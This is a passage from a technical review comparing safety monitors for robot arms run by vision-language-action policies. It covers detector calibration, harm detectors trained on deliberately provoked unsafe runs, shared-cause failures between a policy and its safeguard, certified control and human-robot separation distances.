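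The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developer might have recorded. For any one set, there is about an 8% chance that the true rate exceeds 20%. Stricter targets need more runs, and a 1% target requires at least 99, because with fewer runs k is larger than n and there is no score to use. Römer and colleagues had only ten calibration runs for each real task, which is enough for a constant threshold with a target of about 9%, but not 1%.

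The calculation also provides no information about misses, because it uses no failed runs. If failing runs score 0.5, the detector misses all of them and still meets its false-alarm target. In the FIPER tests, the two kinds of threshold with the guarantee caught 72% and 59% of the failures, while the threshold without it caught 91%. The first two reduced false alarms from 35% to 16% and 13%, but these rates were still above the targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. A likely reason is that the test included successful runs with altered objects, while all the calibration runs came from normal conditions.

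The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run must be statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. Suppose the robot moves to a more cluttered kitchen, and the clutter raises every score by 0.12 without causing any failures. Four of the 19 runs above would then exceed 0.62, so the false-alarm rate would be about 21% instead of 10%. A change that lowers the scores would cause extra misses instead, and nobody would notice until something went wrong. Retraining the policy can have either effect, since it changes the features.

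In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a SAFE-type detector for such changes. They added distractor objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, reran the policy, and used these extra runs to train and calibrate the detector. They then tested it under larger changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and averaged the score over a range of thresholds.

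On a real arm with π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 with SAFE to 0.81 with the extra runs. With π0 it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that a detector would score by raising an alarm on every run. Frequent alarms tend to score well on F1 when most runs fail, as about 58% did here, but both detectors still did poorly. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee. It helps only if the developers' changes resemble what the robot later encounters.

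### Detectors that predict harm

Training a harm detector requires examples of unsafe runs, including some in which the robot completes its task. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) produced many such runs in simulation. Its software places a hazardous or fragile object, such as a knife, where the robot is likely to touch it, then moves the object, for up to ten attempts, until the policy does something unsafe. The policy π0.5 behaved unsafely in 95.5% of these runs and completed its task in 62.1%, so at least 57% of the runs were both unsafe and successful.

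Zhang and colleagues used such runs of π0 to train SimpleVLA-Guard, a small recurrent network that, like SAFE, takes the policy's internal features as input. They also included safe runs with the hazardous object present, so that the network could not just learn to recognise a knife. With the threshold set to allow at most 10% false alarms, the guard caught 73.4% of the unsafe runs on tasks it was trained on and 69.1% on two new tasks.

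When the guard could stop the robot, the share of unsafe runs fell from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. Success in ordinary scenes fell by 4 and 10 percentage points, respectively. The reduction in unsafe runs is large for a detector that needs no object positions while the robot runs. But the test hazards came from the same software as the training hazards, so the figures don't show how well the guard would recognise a different kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues also provoked unsafe behaviour on a real arm, but they report the guard's results only for simulation.

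Some hazards are visible before the robot moves. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to judge an instruction together with an image of the room. For example, "Heat the food in the microwave" is safe if the bowl is ceramic but dangerous if it is metal. The model marks the objects the robot will handle, then nearby objects that could make the task dangerous, and then gives a verdict with a reason. A motion planner can use the marked areas as places to avoid.

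The training set contains 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenes. Lu and colleagues started with photographs of real rooms and used an image editor to insert hazards proposed by a vision-language model. Many scenes have a safe version with the same instruction, such as the same microwave with a ceramic bowl, which discourages the model from treating every microwave as dangerous. Training improved the accuracy of risk identification by 30.58% for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 41.7% for one with 8 billion, and reduced unnecessary warnings by 7.35% and 19.48%, respectively. These figures measure improvement over the untrained models and don't give miss or false-alarm rates. A check on a single image can't detect a hazard that arises later, such as a child walking in.

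Latent safety filters extend the idea of a barrier filter to hazards with no simple distance formula, such as oil spilling from a pan. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model, a learned simulator that compresses camera images into a latent state z and predicts how an action will change it. In one experiment the latent state was a list of 544 numbers. A classifier trained to recognise failures gives each state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative once the failure has happened. The method then computes a safety value, which in simplified form is

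V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. V is the worst margin the robot will reach if it takes the best possible actions from now on. Suppose the oil is still in the pan, with a margin of 0.3, but the arm is moving so fast that even the gentlest possible stop would spill some, with a margin of −0.1. V is then −0.1, although nothing has spilled yet.

While the robot runs, the filter allows the policy's action as long as V stays above a small threshold. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over, which was trained together with V to keep the robot safe. V is reliable only if the world model's predictions are accurate. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in situations it has no knowledge of. For example, it might predict that the oil stays in the pan because it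 has never been trained on a full one. The paper's filter therefore accounts for the world model's uncertainty.

### Code and learned detectors on the same questions

None of these papers compares a code-generated monitor with a learned detector on the same runs with the same sensors. *VLA-Corrector* comes closest, but its written rules used exact positions from the simulator. Code-as-Monitor's task success rates, SAFE's AUROC and SimpleVLA-Guard's catch rate come from different robots, tasks and definitions of failure, so they can't be ranked, but the designs can still be compared.

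Someone has to foresee a hazard to write code that detects it. Training a learned harm detector also requires foresight. Zhang and colleagues defined each unsafe behaviour as a true-or-false condition on the simulator's state, and Lu and colleagues built their scenes around 33 written safety principles. Both groups trained a model to apply written rules from images or features. Failure detectors such as SAFE and FIPER require the least foresight, but they don't cover harm.

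A written rule needs no example runs, although the perception software that supplies its inputs may need a lot of training data. Among learned detectors, FIPER needed 10 to 50 successful runs per task, and SAFE's real-robot experiment used 780 runs, half of them failures. Recording failures with a knife or hot oil on a real robot is dangerous, so developers depend on simulators for the cases that matter most.

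A monitor's speed depends on more than computing time. The Progress Probe takes 0.026 milliseconds to run, but it needs fresh features, which the policy produces only once per chunk. If each chunk lasts half a second, the probe produces two results a second. A generated program with its own object tracker can keep checking between chunks, but only after a delay at the start of each subgoal while the language model writes the program.

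A generated monitor can report that the pan has tilted by 17 degrees, so the planner has a specific error to correct. SAFE outputs only a single number. HomeGuard gives a reason and marks the objects involved, but a model generates the reason, which can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

A coded tilt limit still applies in an unfamiliar kitchen as long as the tracker can follow the pan, but a hazard that no rule covers raises no alarm. Novelty scores instead raise alarms on harmless changes. Detectors based on internal features fall somewhere in between. Their AUROC held up on new tasks in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, but their F1 was poor on Rajaprakash and colleagues' real arm.

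A formal proof covers a program's logic but not the accuracy of its inputs, and conformal calibration limits only false alarms. Neither limits how many failures a monitor misses in the real world. Calibrating on failed runs could limit misses for similar failures, but Römer and colleagues avoid collecting such data.

### The dispute over rules

Lu and colleagues argue that written rules cannot cover the hazards in a real home. Danger often comes from a combination of objects, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A kitchen with 40 objects has 780 pairs, and five possible actions bring the total to 3,900 cases, not counting object states such as hot or wet. Lu and colleagues consider it impractical to write all the predicates by hand or to extract every relevant detail from a cluttered scene.

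But one rule can cover many pairs. "No metal in the microwave" applies to every fork and foil tray. The hard part is recognising the metal, which HomeGuard also has to do. The objection is also weaker against code-generated monitors, because the model writes rules only for the objects and task at hand.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) make the opposite case in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. When a single incident can do serious damage, they argue, developers need to know whether an action is impossible, and a learned check can only make it less likely. They examined three benchmarks for software agents, which are language models that use tools such as a booking system. Ordinary code could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a flight that has already departed. When the requirements appeared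 only in the model's instructions, agents broke ones that code could have enforced in 20% to 78% of tasks. With the code checks in place, these violations disappeared and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

Hong and colleagues excluded robotics papers from their review of benchmarks, and their 74% is unlikely to carry over to robots. A booking system has a record of whether a flight has departed, while a robot has to estimate whether a bowl is metal. By their standard, many code-generated monitors could not provide guarantees. They count a guardrail as probabilistic if a language model writes its rules or code, since nobody can be sure which program the model will write. For example, GPT-4o might leave out a constraint the next time it writes a program for Code-as-Monitor.

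Written code and learned detectors suit different hazards. A written rule is better when software can measure the hazard reliably, for example by checking joint speed or reading a chemical's barcode, because a model's guess would add nothing. If detecting the hazard requires recognising an unusual combination in a cluttered image, a learned check may be the only practical option, and developers have to accept that it will miss some cases.

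### Combining safeguards

In their survey, Wan and colleagues compare methods by availability (how easily, early and often they give a verdict) and credibility (how much a good score reveals about the task). They found a broader pattern of credibility tending to fall as availability rises, across people, written rules, trained models and signals from within the policy. A person's judgement best reflects what the task was meant to achieve, but it is slow and expensive. A policy's own uncertainty is easy to obtain, but it describes the policy and is only indirect evidence about the pan.

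This judgement applies to broad groups, and individual methods can be exceptions. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, the Progress Probe's AUROC was within about 0.01 of a vision-language model's, and the probe took less than a ten-thousandth of the time. Written rules also seem to need few resources only if one ignores those needed to obtain the state they depend on.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) concludes that robots need several safeguards around the policy. It distinguishes action safety (the motion respects physical limits), decision safety (the action makes sense in its context) and human-centred safety (the robot respects people's intentions and norms). For example, a barrier filter can keep a robot's hand away from a cook but has no information about whether the cook wanted the hot pan moved. The paper proposes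 separate modules for monitoring and intervention, which developers can replace without retraining the policy. It also suggests dividing caution between the modules, because a robot may hardly move if each module adds its own large safety margin. These are arguments about design, not experimental results.

Adding monitors reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose one monitor misses 30% of spills and another misses 25%, and either can stop the robot. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 7.5%. With false-alarm rates of 8% and 10%, the pair stops about 17% of good runs. Errors are often not independent, especially when both monitors use the same camera, so the actual reduction in misses may be much smaller.

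The choice therefore depends on the hazard. The table gives a reasonable first choice for each type, on the evidence so far.

| Hazard | Suitable safeguard | What it will still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive speed or joint movement | Fixed limits based on joint readings | Harm at low speed, such as a burn or a cut |
| Collision with a person or object | Barrier filter for the whole arm and the held object, plus a speed limit | Obstacles that perception misses or misplaces, and people who move too fast |
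| Known forbidden combination, such as acid and bleach | Written rule on the action and the contents | Wrong labels, unlisted combinations and accidental spills |
| Measurable change in an object, such as a tilting pan | Code-generated monitor with reviewed limits | Constraints the model omitted, tracking errors, heat and force |
| Danger from the surroundings, such as metal in a microwave | Vision-language check before the task, with written rules for known cases | Hidden objects and hazards that arise later |
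| Missed grasp or stalled task | Failure detector on internal features | Harm during a successful run, and small visual changes such as a few spilled beans |
| Unfamiliar scene that confuses the policy | Combined novelty and uncertainty scores | Confident mistakes in familiar scenes |
| Unsafe contact that is hard to measure while the robot runs | Detector trained on elicited unsafe runs | Kinds of harm absent from training, and about three in ten of the familiar kinds |
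| Spill or other outcome with no simple formula | Latent safety filter | Outcomes that the world model predicts wrongly |

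## When the safeguard sees through the policy's eyes

A robot needs its safeguard most when the policy has made a mistake, so the safeguard's failure rate in those cases is what matters. If the two share cameras, software or models, a single fault, such as the wrong depth reading in the pan example, can lead the policy to choose a dangerous action and the safeguard to approve it (a common-cause failure).

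### Five parts that a policy and its safeguard can share

The sensor is the most obvious part that a policy and its safeguard can share. Suppose low sun reflects off a steel worktop and turns part of the camera image white, just where a child is reaching for a spoon. The policy moves the arm towards the child's hand, and a safeguard that uses the same image classifies the path as clear. A better object detector wouldn't help, because the image contains no trace of the hand.

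A perception model can also miss something that the camera recorded. Suppose a drinking glass beside the stove is visible in the image, but the detector returns no box for it. If the planner and the barrier filter both get their objects from this detector, the arm knocks the glass off the counter. A VLA has its own image encoder, so it may avoid the glass even when the detector fails. But if few transparent objects appeared in either network's training images, both may well miss the glass.

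Many robots keep a list of objects and their positions that several programs read. If the cook slides the pan 20 centimetres to the left after the detector has correctly located it, the planner and the monitor both use the old position until the list is updated. AEGIS can have a similar problem because it locates the obstacle only once, although its VLA continues to receive new images.

Other safeguards use the policy's internal features. If the instruction is to pick up a mug but the policy attends to the glass next to it, a safeguard that takes its target from the policy's attention will also treat the glass as the target.

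The last shared part is the language model that writes both the plan and the check, which in Code-as-Monitor is GPT-4o. If the model overlooks a toddler on the kitchen floor, it leaves a detour out of the plan and a minimum distance to people out of the check, so no alarm sounds even if the cameras and the tracker work perfectly.

### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

Suppose the policy and the safeguard each overlook an object in the robot's path 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both overlook it in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases.

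Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to account for shared causes. It splits each component's failure rate p into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable both components at once, and the rest arises separately in each. The chance that both fail is then approximately

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If a tenth of the failures are shared, this gives 0.002 + 0.018² = 0.0023, or 0.23%.

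| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both overlook the object | Per 10,000 objects | Objects the safeguard catches after the policy has overlooked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 4 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 23 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.01% | 101 | about 50% |
| 100% | 2% | 200 | 0% |

Sharing a tenth of the failures makes a double failure almost six times as common. It also limits how much a better safeguard can help, since eliminating every failure that belongs to the safeguard alone would lower the double-failure rate only from 0.23% to 0.20%. Testing the safeguard by itself doesn't reveal the problem, because the safeguard catches 98% of all objects in every row. Estimating β requires counting how often the policy and the safeguard fail on the same object.

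A safeguard written separately from the policy can still fail in the same cases. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They took 27 programs that students at two universities had written from the same specification and ran each on a million test inputs. The programs were mostly very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues also warn in *Certified Control* (2021) that a second implementation adds less confidence than people often assume. Knight and Leveson didn't test neural networks, but an image that is hard for one network, such as a dim view of a thin wire, is probably hard for others too.

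### KNOWS: taking the target from the policy's attention

A barrier filter for a robot arm has to exempt the object the arm is supposed to pick up. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to decide which object is the obstacle, but the model is too slow to run at every control step. The KNOWS filter (Park et al., June 2026) takes the target from the policy instead.

When a VLA computes an action, components called attention heads assign each small patch of the camera image a weight that controls how much it contributes to the result. Park and colleagues recorded these weights for every head of the VLA π0.5 in four simulated runs. A few heads consistently gave the most weight to the object the arm was approaching, or to the destination once the arm was carrying something. The team used the best head in all the main experiments.

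At each control step, a segmentation model outlines every movable object. The software adds up the attention inside each outline over the last few frames and divides it by the outlined area, so that large objects don't win merely because of their size:

density = attention inside the outline / area of the outline.

Suppose a mug gets 30% of the attention and covers 2% of the image, while a pan gets 40% and covers 10%. Dividing attention by area gives densities of 15 and 4, so the filter treats the mug as the target and lets the hand approach only the mug. If the two highest densities are too similar, it keeps the hand away from every object. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, but the complete safeguard takes 49, just under the 50 available per step at 20 steps per second.

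Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO with added obstacles that move for 1.5 seconds during the run. They compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. The table shows the share of runs with a collision, averaged over the benchmark's four task groups.

| Obstacle | No filter | Obstacle located once | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
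| Static, near the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Static, in the robot's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

KNOWS is clearly better with moving obstacles. The robot completed its task without a collision in 56% of these runs with KNOWS, compared with 26% with the other filter. With static obstacles, KNOWS had more collisions in seven of the eight combinations of task group and obstacle position, though Park and colleagues call the two filters comparable. The largest gap was on long tasks with the obstacle in the robot's path, where the robot collided in 79 of 200 runs with KNOWS and 28 of 200 with the other filter. Some of this gap may be because KNOWS had to locate every object by camera.

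The exemption itself is a more serious weakness. Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug but reaches for the wine glass beside it. A filter that identified the target independently of the policy would keep the hand away from the glass. Because the policy's attention is on the glass, KNOWS would exempt it and protect the mug, leaving the object most at risk unprotected.

No experiment in the paper deliberately makes the policy pursue the wrong object. The closest one analyses 80 runs on long tasks in which the software recorded the policy's attention but didn't use it for filtering. Attention density on the correct object early in the run separated the 44 successful runs from the 36 failed ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Failed runs tended to have less attention on the correct object, but the paper doesn't report where the rest of it went. If it was spread over several objects, KNOWS would have exempted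 nothing and stayed cautious. If it was concentrated on one wrong object, KNOWS would have exempted that one. Some collisions in the main results may have happened this way, but the paper doesn't count them separately.

### OGAM: comparing attention with the instruction

A monitor can look for this mistake by checking whether the policy's attention is on the objects that the instruction names. The monitor in *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the attention among the named objects, the strongest competitor, all remaining objects and the gripper. For "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl and the plate are the named objects, and the stove might be the strongest competitor.

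OGAM then compares these shares over time with those from a recorded successful run. Good runs can differ in speed, so it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of one recording until it matches the other as closely as possible. One score measures how much the run so far differs from the beginning of the successful run, and it rises when the robot goes for the wrong object. A robot that stalls at the start can still match the beginning, so a second score measures whether the whole sequence has appeared. OGAM stops the robot when either score stays above its threshold for three seconds. It sets each threshold from successful runs, using a variant of conformal calibration that lacks the usual formal guarantee.

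The main test used reworded instructions for ten simulated kitchen tasks, with 130 runs for each of four VLAs. OGAM stopped 106 of the 118 failed runs (90%) and 16 of the 402 successful ones (4%). In most of the failures it didn't stop, the policy's attention was on the correct object but the hand missed it. The median stopping time was between 5 and 12 seconds, depending on the policy, so some damage could occur before the alarm.

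These tests do include policies that pursue the wrong object. In one example, the policy's attention moves from the bowl and drawer named in the instruction to a plate. OGAM stops the robot after five seconds, the earliest its settings allow. The paper doesn't report how many of the 118 failures involved a wrong object, so the catch rate for them is unknown.

Another experiment suggests that such mistakes are common when instructions are unfamiliar. Darwish and colleagues combined known actions and objects into 87 new instructions, of which 24 were feasible. None of the four VLAs followed any of the instructions. Of OpenVLA's runs, 42 involved objects the instruction didn't name, and in three the robot tipped over a wine bottle. The paper reports that OGAM rejected all 87 cases. But since no run succeeded, a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar instruction would have done just as well.

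OGAM still depends on the policy's internal features, but the object labels come from a separate source. If the policy mistakes a glass for the mug, its attention falls on an outline labelled "glass", which doesn't match the instruction. In the main test, the simulator supplied the outlines and labels. When separate vision models supplied most of them, the catch rate fell by at most five percentage points. On a real robot, a detector could make the same mistake as the policy and label the glass "mug". The policy's attention would then match the instruction, and OGAM would raise no alarm. Neither KNOWS nor OGAM has results from a real robot.

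### Evidence that a small monitor can check

A developer could instead give the safeguard its own complete perception system. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is unsatisfactory for self-driving cars. They want a monitor to be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove its code correct. They also want it to be tolerant, so that it intervenes only when an action is dangerous, and sensitive, so that it prevents accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions. In their view, a conventional monitor cannot meet all three requirements.

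The main example is a laser scanner in snow. Snowflakes near the car reflect some of the laser beams. If the monitor brakes when more than 10% of the measured points are close, it misses a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams than that. If the threshold is low enough to catch the motorcycle, snow can make the car brake on an empty road. A monitor that avoids both errors has to distinguish snow from motorcycles, and software that does this well is hard to verify.

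Simple backup controllers work better when perception is not the difficult part. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The backup can be simpler because it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image.

The argument is strong for hazards that software has to recognise, but it doesn't apply to every robot safeguard. A joint-speed limit can meet all three requirements, because a sensor in the joint measures the speed directly.

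Jackson and colleagues propose a monitor that does no recognition of its own. The main controller sends it a proposed action together with evidence that the action is safe, called a certificate. To drive ahead, the controller selects laser points that show a clear lane. The scanner signs its readings digitally, so the controller can leave points out but can't invent them. The monitor then checks that

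- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away,
- the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other and from bottom to top, and
- no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed limit.

Suppose the largest permitted gap is 10 centimetres, and the controller mistakes a dog 30 centimetres wide and tall for snow. The controller removes the dog's points, which leaves a hole at least 30 centimetres wide, so the monitor rejects the certificate even though its code cannot recognise a dog.

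Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the controller had removed the confetti from them, and rejected certificates when the controller had wrongly removed the cables. It has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. The researchers proved by hand that the 32 lines meet their specification. They also used the solver Z3 to check, for up to 100 laser points, that an accepted certificate rules out any obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps. They give no miss or false-alarm rates from the driving tests.

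In this design, the monitor and the policy no longer share a perception model or an object list, but they still share a sensor. As with VeBot, a glass door can defeat it, because the scanner signs a point behind the door and the certificate is valid. The monitor also can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole.

The idea is harder to apply to a robot arm controlled by a VLA, which turns images into actions in one network and produces no such evidence. A separate program could assemble the certificate, but an arm has to touch the object it picks up, so a certificate of empty space would fail at every grasp. Some program would still have to decide which object to exempt, the decision that KNOWS takes from the policy.

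### Different sensors, force and joint readings

A safeguard can avoid sharing a sensor fault with the policy by using a different type of sensor. The reflection on the worktop doesn't blind a radar or laser scanner, so a safeguard that uses one can still detect the child's hand. But the developer has to pay for the extra hardware and align its measurements with the robot's position, and the new sensor has its own errors.

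A second sensor helps less with other faults that the policy and safeguard share. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that a backup sensor can address a hardware defect but not a "semantic shift", in which familiar objects look different from those in the training data. Their example is a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. A simple laser check doesn't depend on recognizing objects, but it can't distinguish a pedestrian from a car, so it must treat both with the same caution and will often stop unnecessarily.

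Force and joint sensors are independent of the cameras, and many robots already have them. If the gripper is supposed to hold a cup but its fingers have closed completely, the joint readings show that the cup is missing. A force sensor can detect that the arm has hit a person whom every camera missed. A safeguard that uses these readings can catch both events even when a camera fault has misled the policy. But the sensors give no warning before contact and don't detect heat or sharp edges.

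A force monitor leaves the robot little time to react after contact. In the earlier impact example, with the hand moving at half a metre per second, the force passes 30 newtons after 2.4 milliseconds and peaks at 158 newtons after 20 milliseconds. A monitor with a 30-newton threshold therefore leaves the robot less than 18 milliseconds to reduce the peak, so force sensing is useful alongside a speed limit but is a poor replacement for one.

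### Checking the image against the robot's motion

Joint readings can also show that the camera image is wrong. If the joints have just moved the gripper 10 centimetres left but the gripper hasn't moved in the image, the image is probably old. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a safeguard on this principle. It uses the arm's geometry to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should move, then compares this with what the camera shows. It also checks whether the policy's proposed actions fit the recent motion.

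The team tested ActFovea with the VLA π0 on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs per condition. The disturbances can have accidental causes, such as a slow network connection, or be deliberate.

| Disturbance | Success without ActFovea | Success with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 93% | about 93–94% |
| Pattern covering part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Images three frames behind the joint readings | 76.2% | 86.0% |
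| Gradual drift in the actions | 83.1% | 90.1% |

When the image froze permanently, ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs, on average two small movements after detecting the fault. A simpler safeguard that paused whenever images seemed old did no harm in undisturbed runs, but with delayed images it paused so much that no run succeeded. The comparison with the joint readings therefore adds something beyond a check for old images.

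ActFovea detects a shared image fault and can sometimes repair it. To remove a pattern, it needs a clean image from before the pattern appeared, so it may be unable to repair glare that is present from the start. It also can't detect a glass that the perception model has missed, because the image is fresh and moves as the joint readings predict, so the check passes. Yu and colleagues state that their method provides no formal guarantee against collisions, and they tested it only in simulation.

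### Margins for errors of known size

If engineers know how large a perception error can be, they can design the filter to tolerate it. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor et al., 2020) tightens the barrier condition by an amount that grows with ε, the largest possible error in the estimated state. Part of this amount is the same for every command, and part increases with the size of the command, because a large movement does more harm if the estimated direction to the obstacle is wrong.

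For a gripper that moves straight towards a stationary obstacle, the condition reduces to

permitted step = γ(ĥ − ε),

where ĥ is the estimated distance minus the safety margin. In the earlier barrier example, γ was 0.25 and ĥ was 8 centimetres, which allowed a step of 2 centimetres. If the estimate can be wrong by 3 centimetres, the step shrinks to 0.25 × (8 − 3) = 1.25 centimetres. The gripper now stops approaching at an estimated distance of 5 centimetres, so at least 2 centimetres of true distance remain. Without the correction, an error of this size led to contact.

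The stricter condition reduces the robot's reach. If the obstacle is 3 centimetres farther away than estimated, the gripper stops 8 centimetres short of it, and the robot can't pick up a cup closer to the obstacle than that. There may also be moments when no action satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues mention that engineers often let the filter break the condition in such cases, with a heavy penalty in the calculation for doing so. The robot then keeps moving, but the guarantee no longer holds.

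With the margin, the shared error remains but is harmless as long as it stays within the bound. Dean and colleagues prove that the robot remains safe under this assumption and demonstrate the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) later used it on a real Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera. The bound is realistic for an obstacle whose measured position is a few centimetres off. But if the detector misses a glass completely, the software has no estimated position to add a margin to, so the margin can't keep the arm away from the glass.

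### Monitoring perception and duplicating hardware

Many monitors assume the estimated positions are correct, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. Others check the perception system itself. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes monitors that learn from past failures, look for inconsistencies or estimate the perception model's uncertainty. For example, one method compares the two images of a stereo camera and tracks objects from frame to frame. If the detector finds a glass in the left image but not in the right, or loses it after several frames, it has probably overlooked something. But if the detector misses the glass in every image, the method finds no inconsistency. Uncertainty estimates can also miss errors, because neural networks often make mistakes with high confidence when conditions differ from their training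 data.

Viewing conditions can also warn that perception may be unreliable. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn readable rules that link weather, lighting and image quality to a detector's errors. One rule might classify images of a city street as reliable in clear weather, by day and with good contrast. Such a rule can flag a camera working in fog, but it would miss errors caused by the object itself. A clean glass on a bright kitchen counter can be hard to detect because it is transparent, even though the scene would meet every condition for reliable perception.

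Such monitors detect a shared fault but do not correct it. After the alarm, the robot still has no correct position for the glass, so it has to stop or locate the glass some other way.

Duplicating the computer removes another set of shared faults. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use two identical computers with separate memory and power supplies to detect people near a robot. Each processes the camera images independently and monitors the other for signs of failure. When the team deliberately triggered faults, the system detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds, a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds and a sensor fault in about 2 seconds. The system is designed to wait longer on sensor faults to avoid false alarms from brief interruptions. Restarting a computer after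 a serious fault takes about 40 seconds, while the other keeps working.

In this design, β may be close to zero for a power failure. It could be close to one for a person hidden behind a shelf, because identical computers running the same detector on similar images tend to overlook the same person. A single value for the whole robot would hide this difference, so engineers should estimate β separately for each type of fault.

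### When one language model writes both the plan and the check

None of these sensors or computers can add a constraint that the language model left out. RoboGuard keeps manipulative requests away from the model that writes its rules, but GPT-4o writes both the plan and the rules, so it may overlook the same hazard in both.

Having a different company's model write the check may help, but language models learn from overlapping text, and Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that their mistakes will be independent. Hazard templates written by people, as in SafeGate, are more independent, but they take more work and cover only the hazards their writers thought of.

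Before relying on a second model, developers can measure its overlap with the first by giving both models tasks with known hazards and counting the hazards that both omit. Suppose each model omits 10% of the hazards. If the omissions were independent, both models would omit the same hazard in 1% of cases. If the measured rate is 5%, the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.47, so nearly half of each model's omissions would have a common cause.

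## Responding to an alarm in time

A monitor that correctly detects a hazard can prevent harm only if the alarm comes early enough for the robot to act and the robot still has a safe action available. If a child runs towards a moving arm and the alarm sounds when the child is 20 centimetres away, the arm may not stop before hitting the child.

### Where the time goes

Before the robot can stop, the camera has to record the change and send the image. The monitor then runs its check, which may take milliseconds for a short program and a second or more for a large vision-language model. The software still has to choose a response and pass it to the motor controller, and the arm has to brake. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that actions the robot has already committed to add to the delay. If the controller finishes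 a half-second chunk of actions before it accepts a new command, the response can be delayed by up to half a second.

Average delays understate how long a robot can take to react. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) had a robot arm's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera, then timed how long the arm took to slow down. The longest delays occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. A model that takes 2 seconds per query can therefore need almost 4 seconds to react to a person who appears just after a query starts.

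### The protective separation distance

Factories already have a method for converting these delays into a distance. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, defines a protective separation distance, the smallest gap permitted between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. In 2025, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) took over most of the specification's content as part of the ISO 10218 standard, with a binding annex on this distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the specification's formula as

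S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts braking.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is an allowance for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them.
- Z_d and Z_r are allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

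Suppose a person and a robot move straight towards each other at speeds v_h and v_r. The robot takes T_r seconds to react and T_s seconds to brake evenly to a standstill. The formula then becomes

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½v_r T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The table uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the specification's default when no sensor measures the person's speed. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and brakes in 0.3 seconds. The delays are illustrative, and the totals exclude the three allowances.

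| Reaction time | Person covers | Robot covers before braking | Robot covers while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (fast check) | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 s (chunk finishes first) | 1.28 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 m | 1.93 m |
| 2 s (model query) | 3.68 m | 2.00 m | 0.15 m | 5.83 m |
| 4 s (query started just too early) | 6.88 m | 4.00 m | 0.15 m | 11.03 m |

The allowances can be small if the sensors are good. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 8 centimetres for C and 2 centimetres for each position error, which would raise the first total to 1.01 metres.

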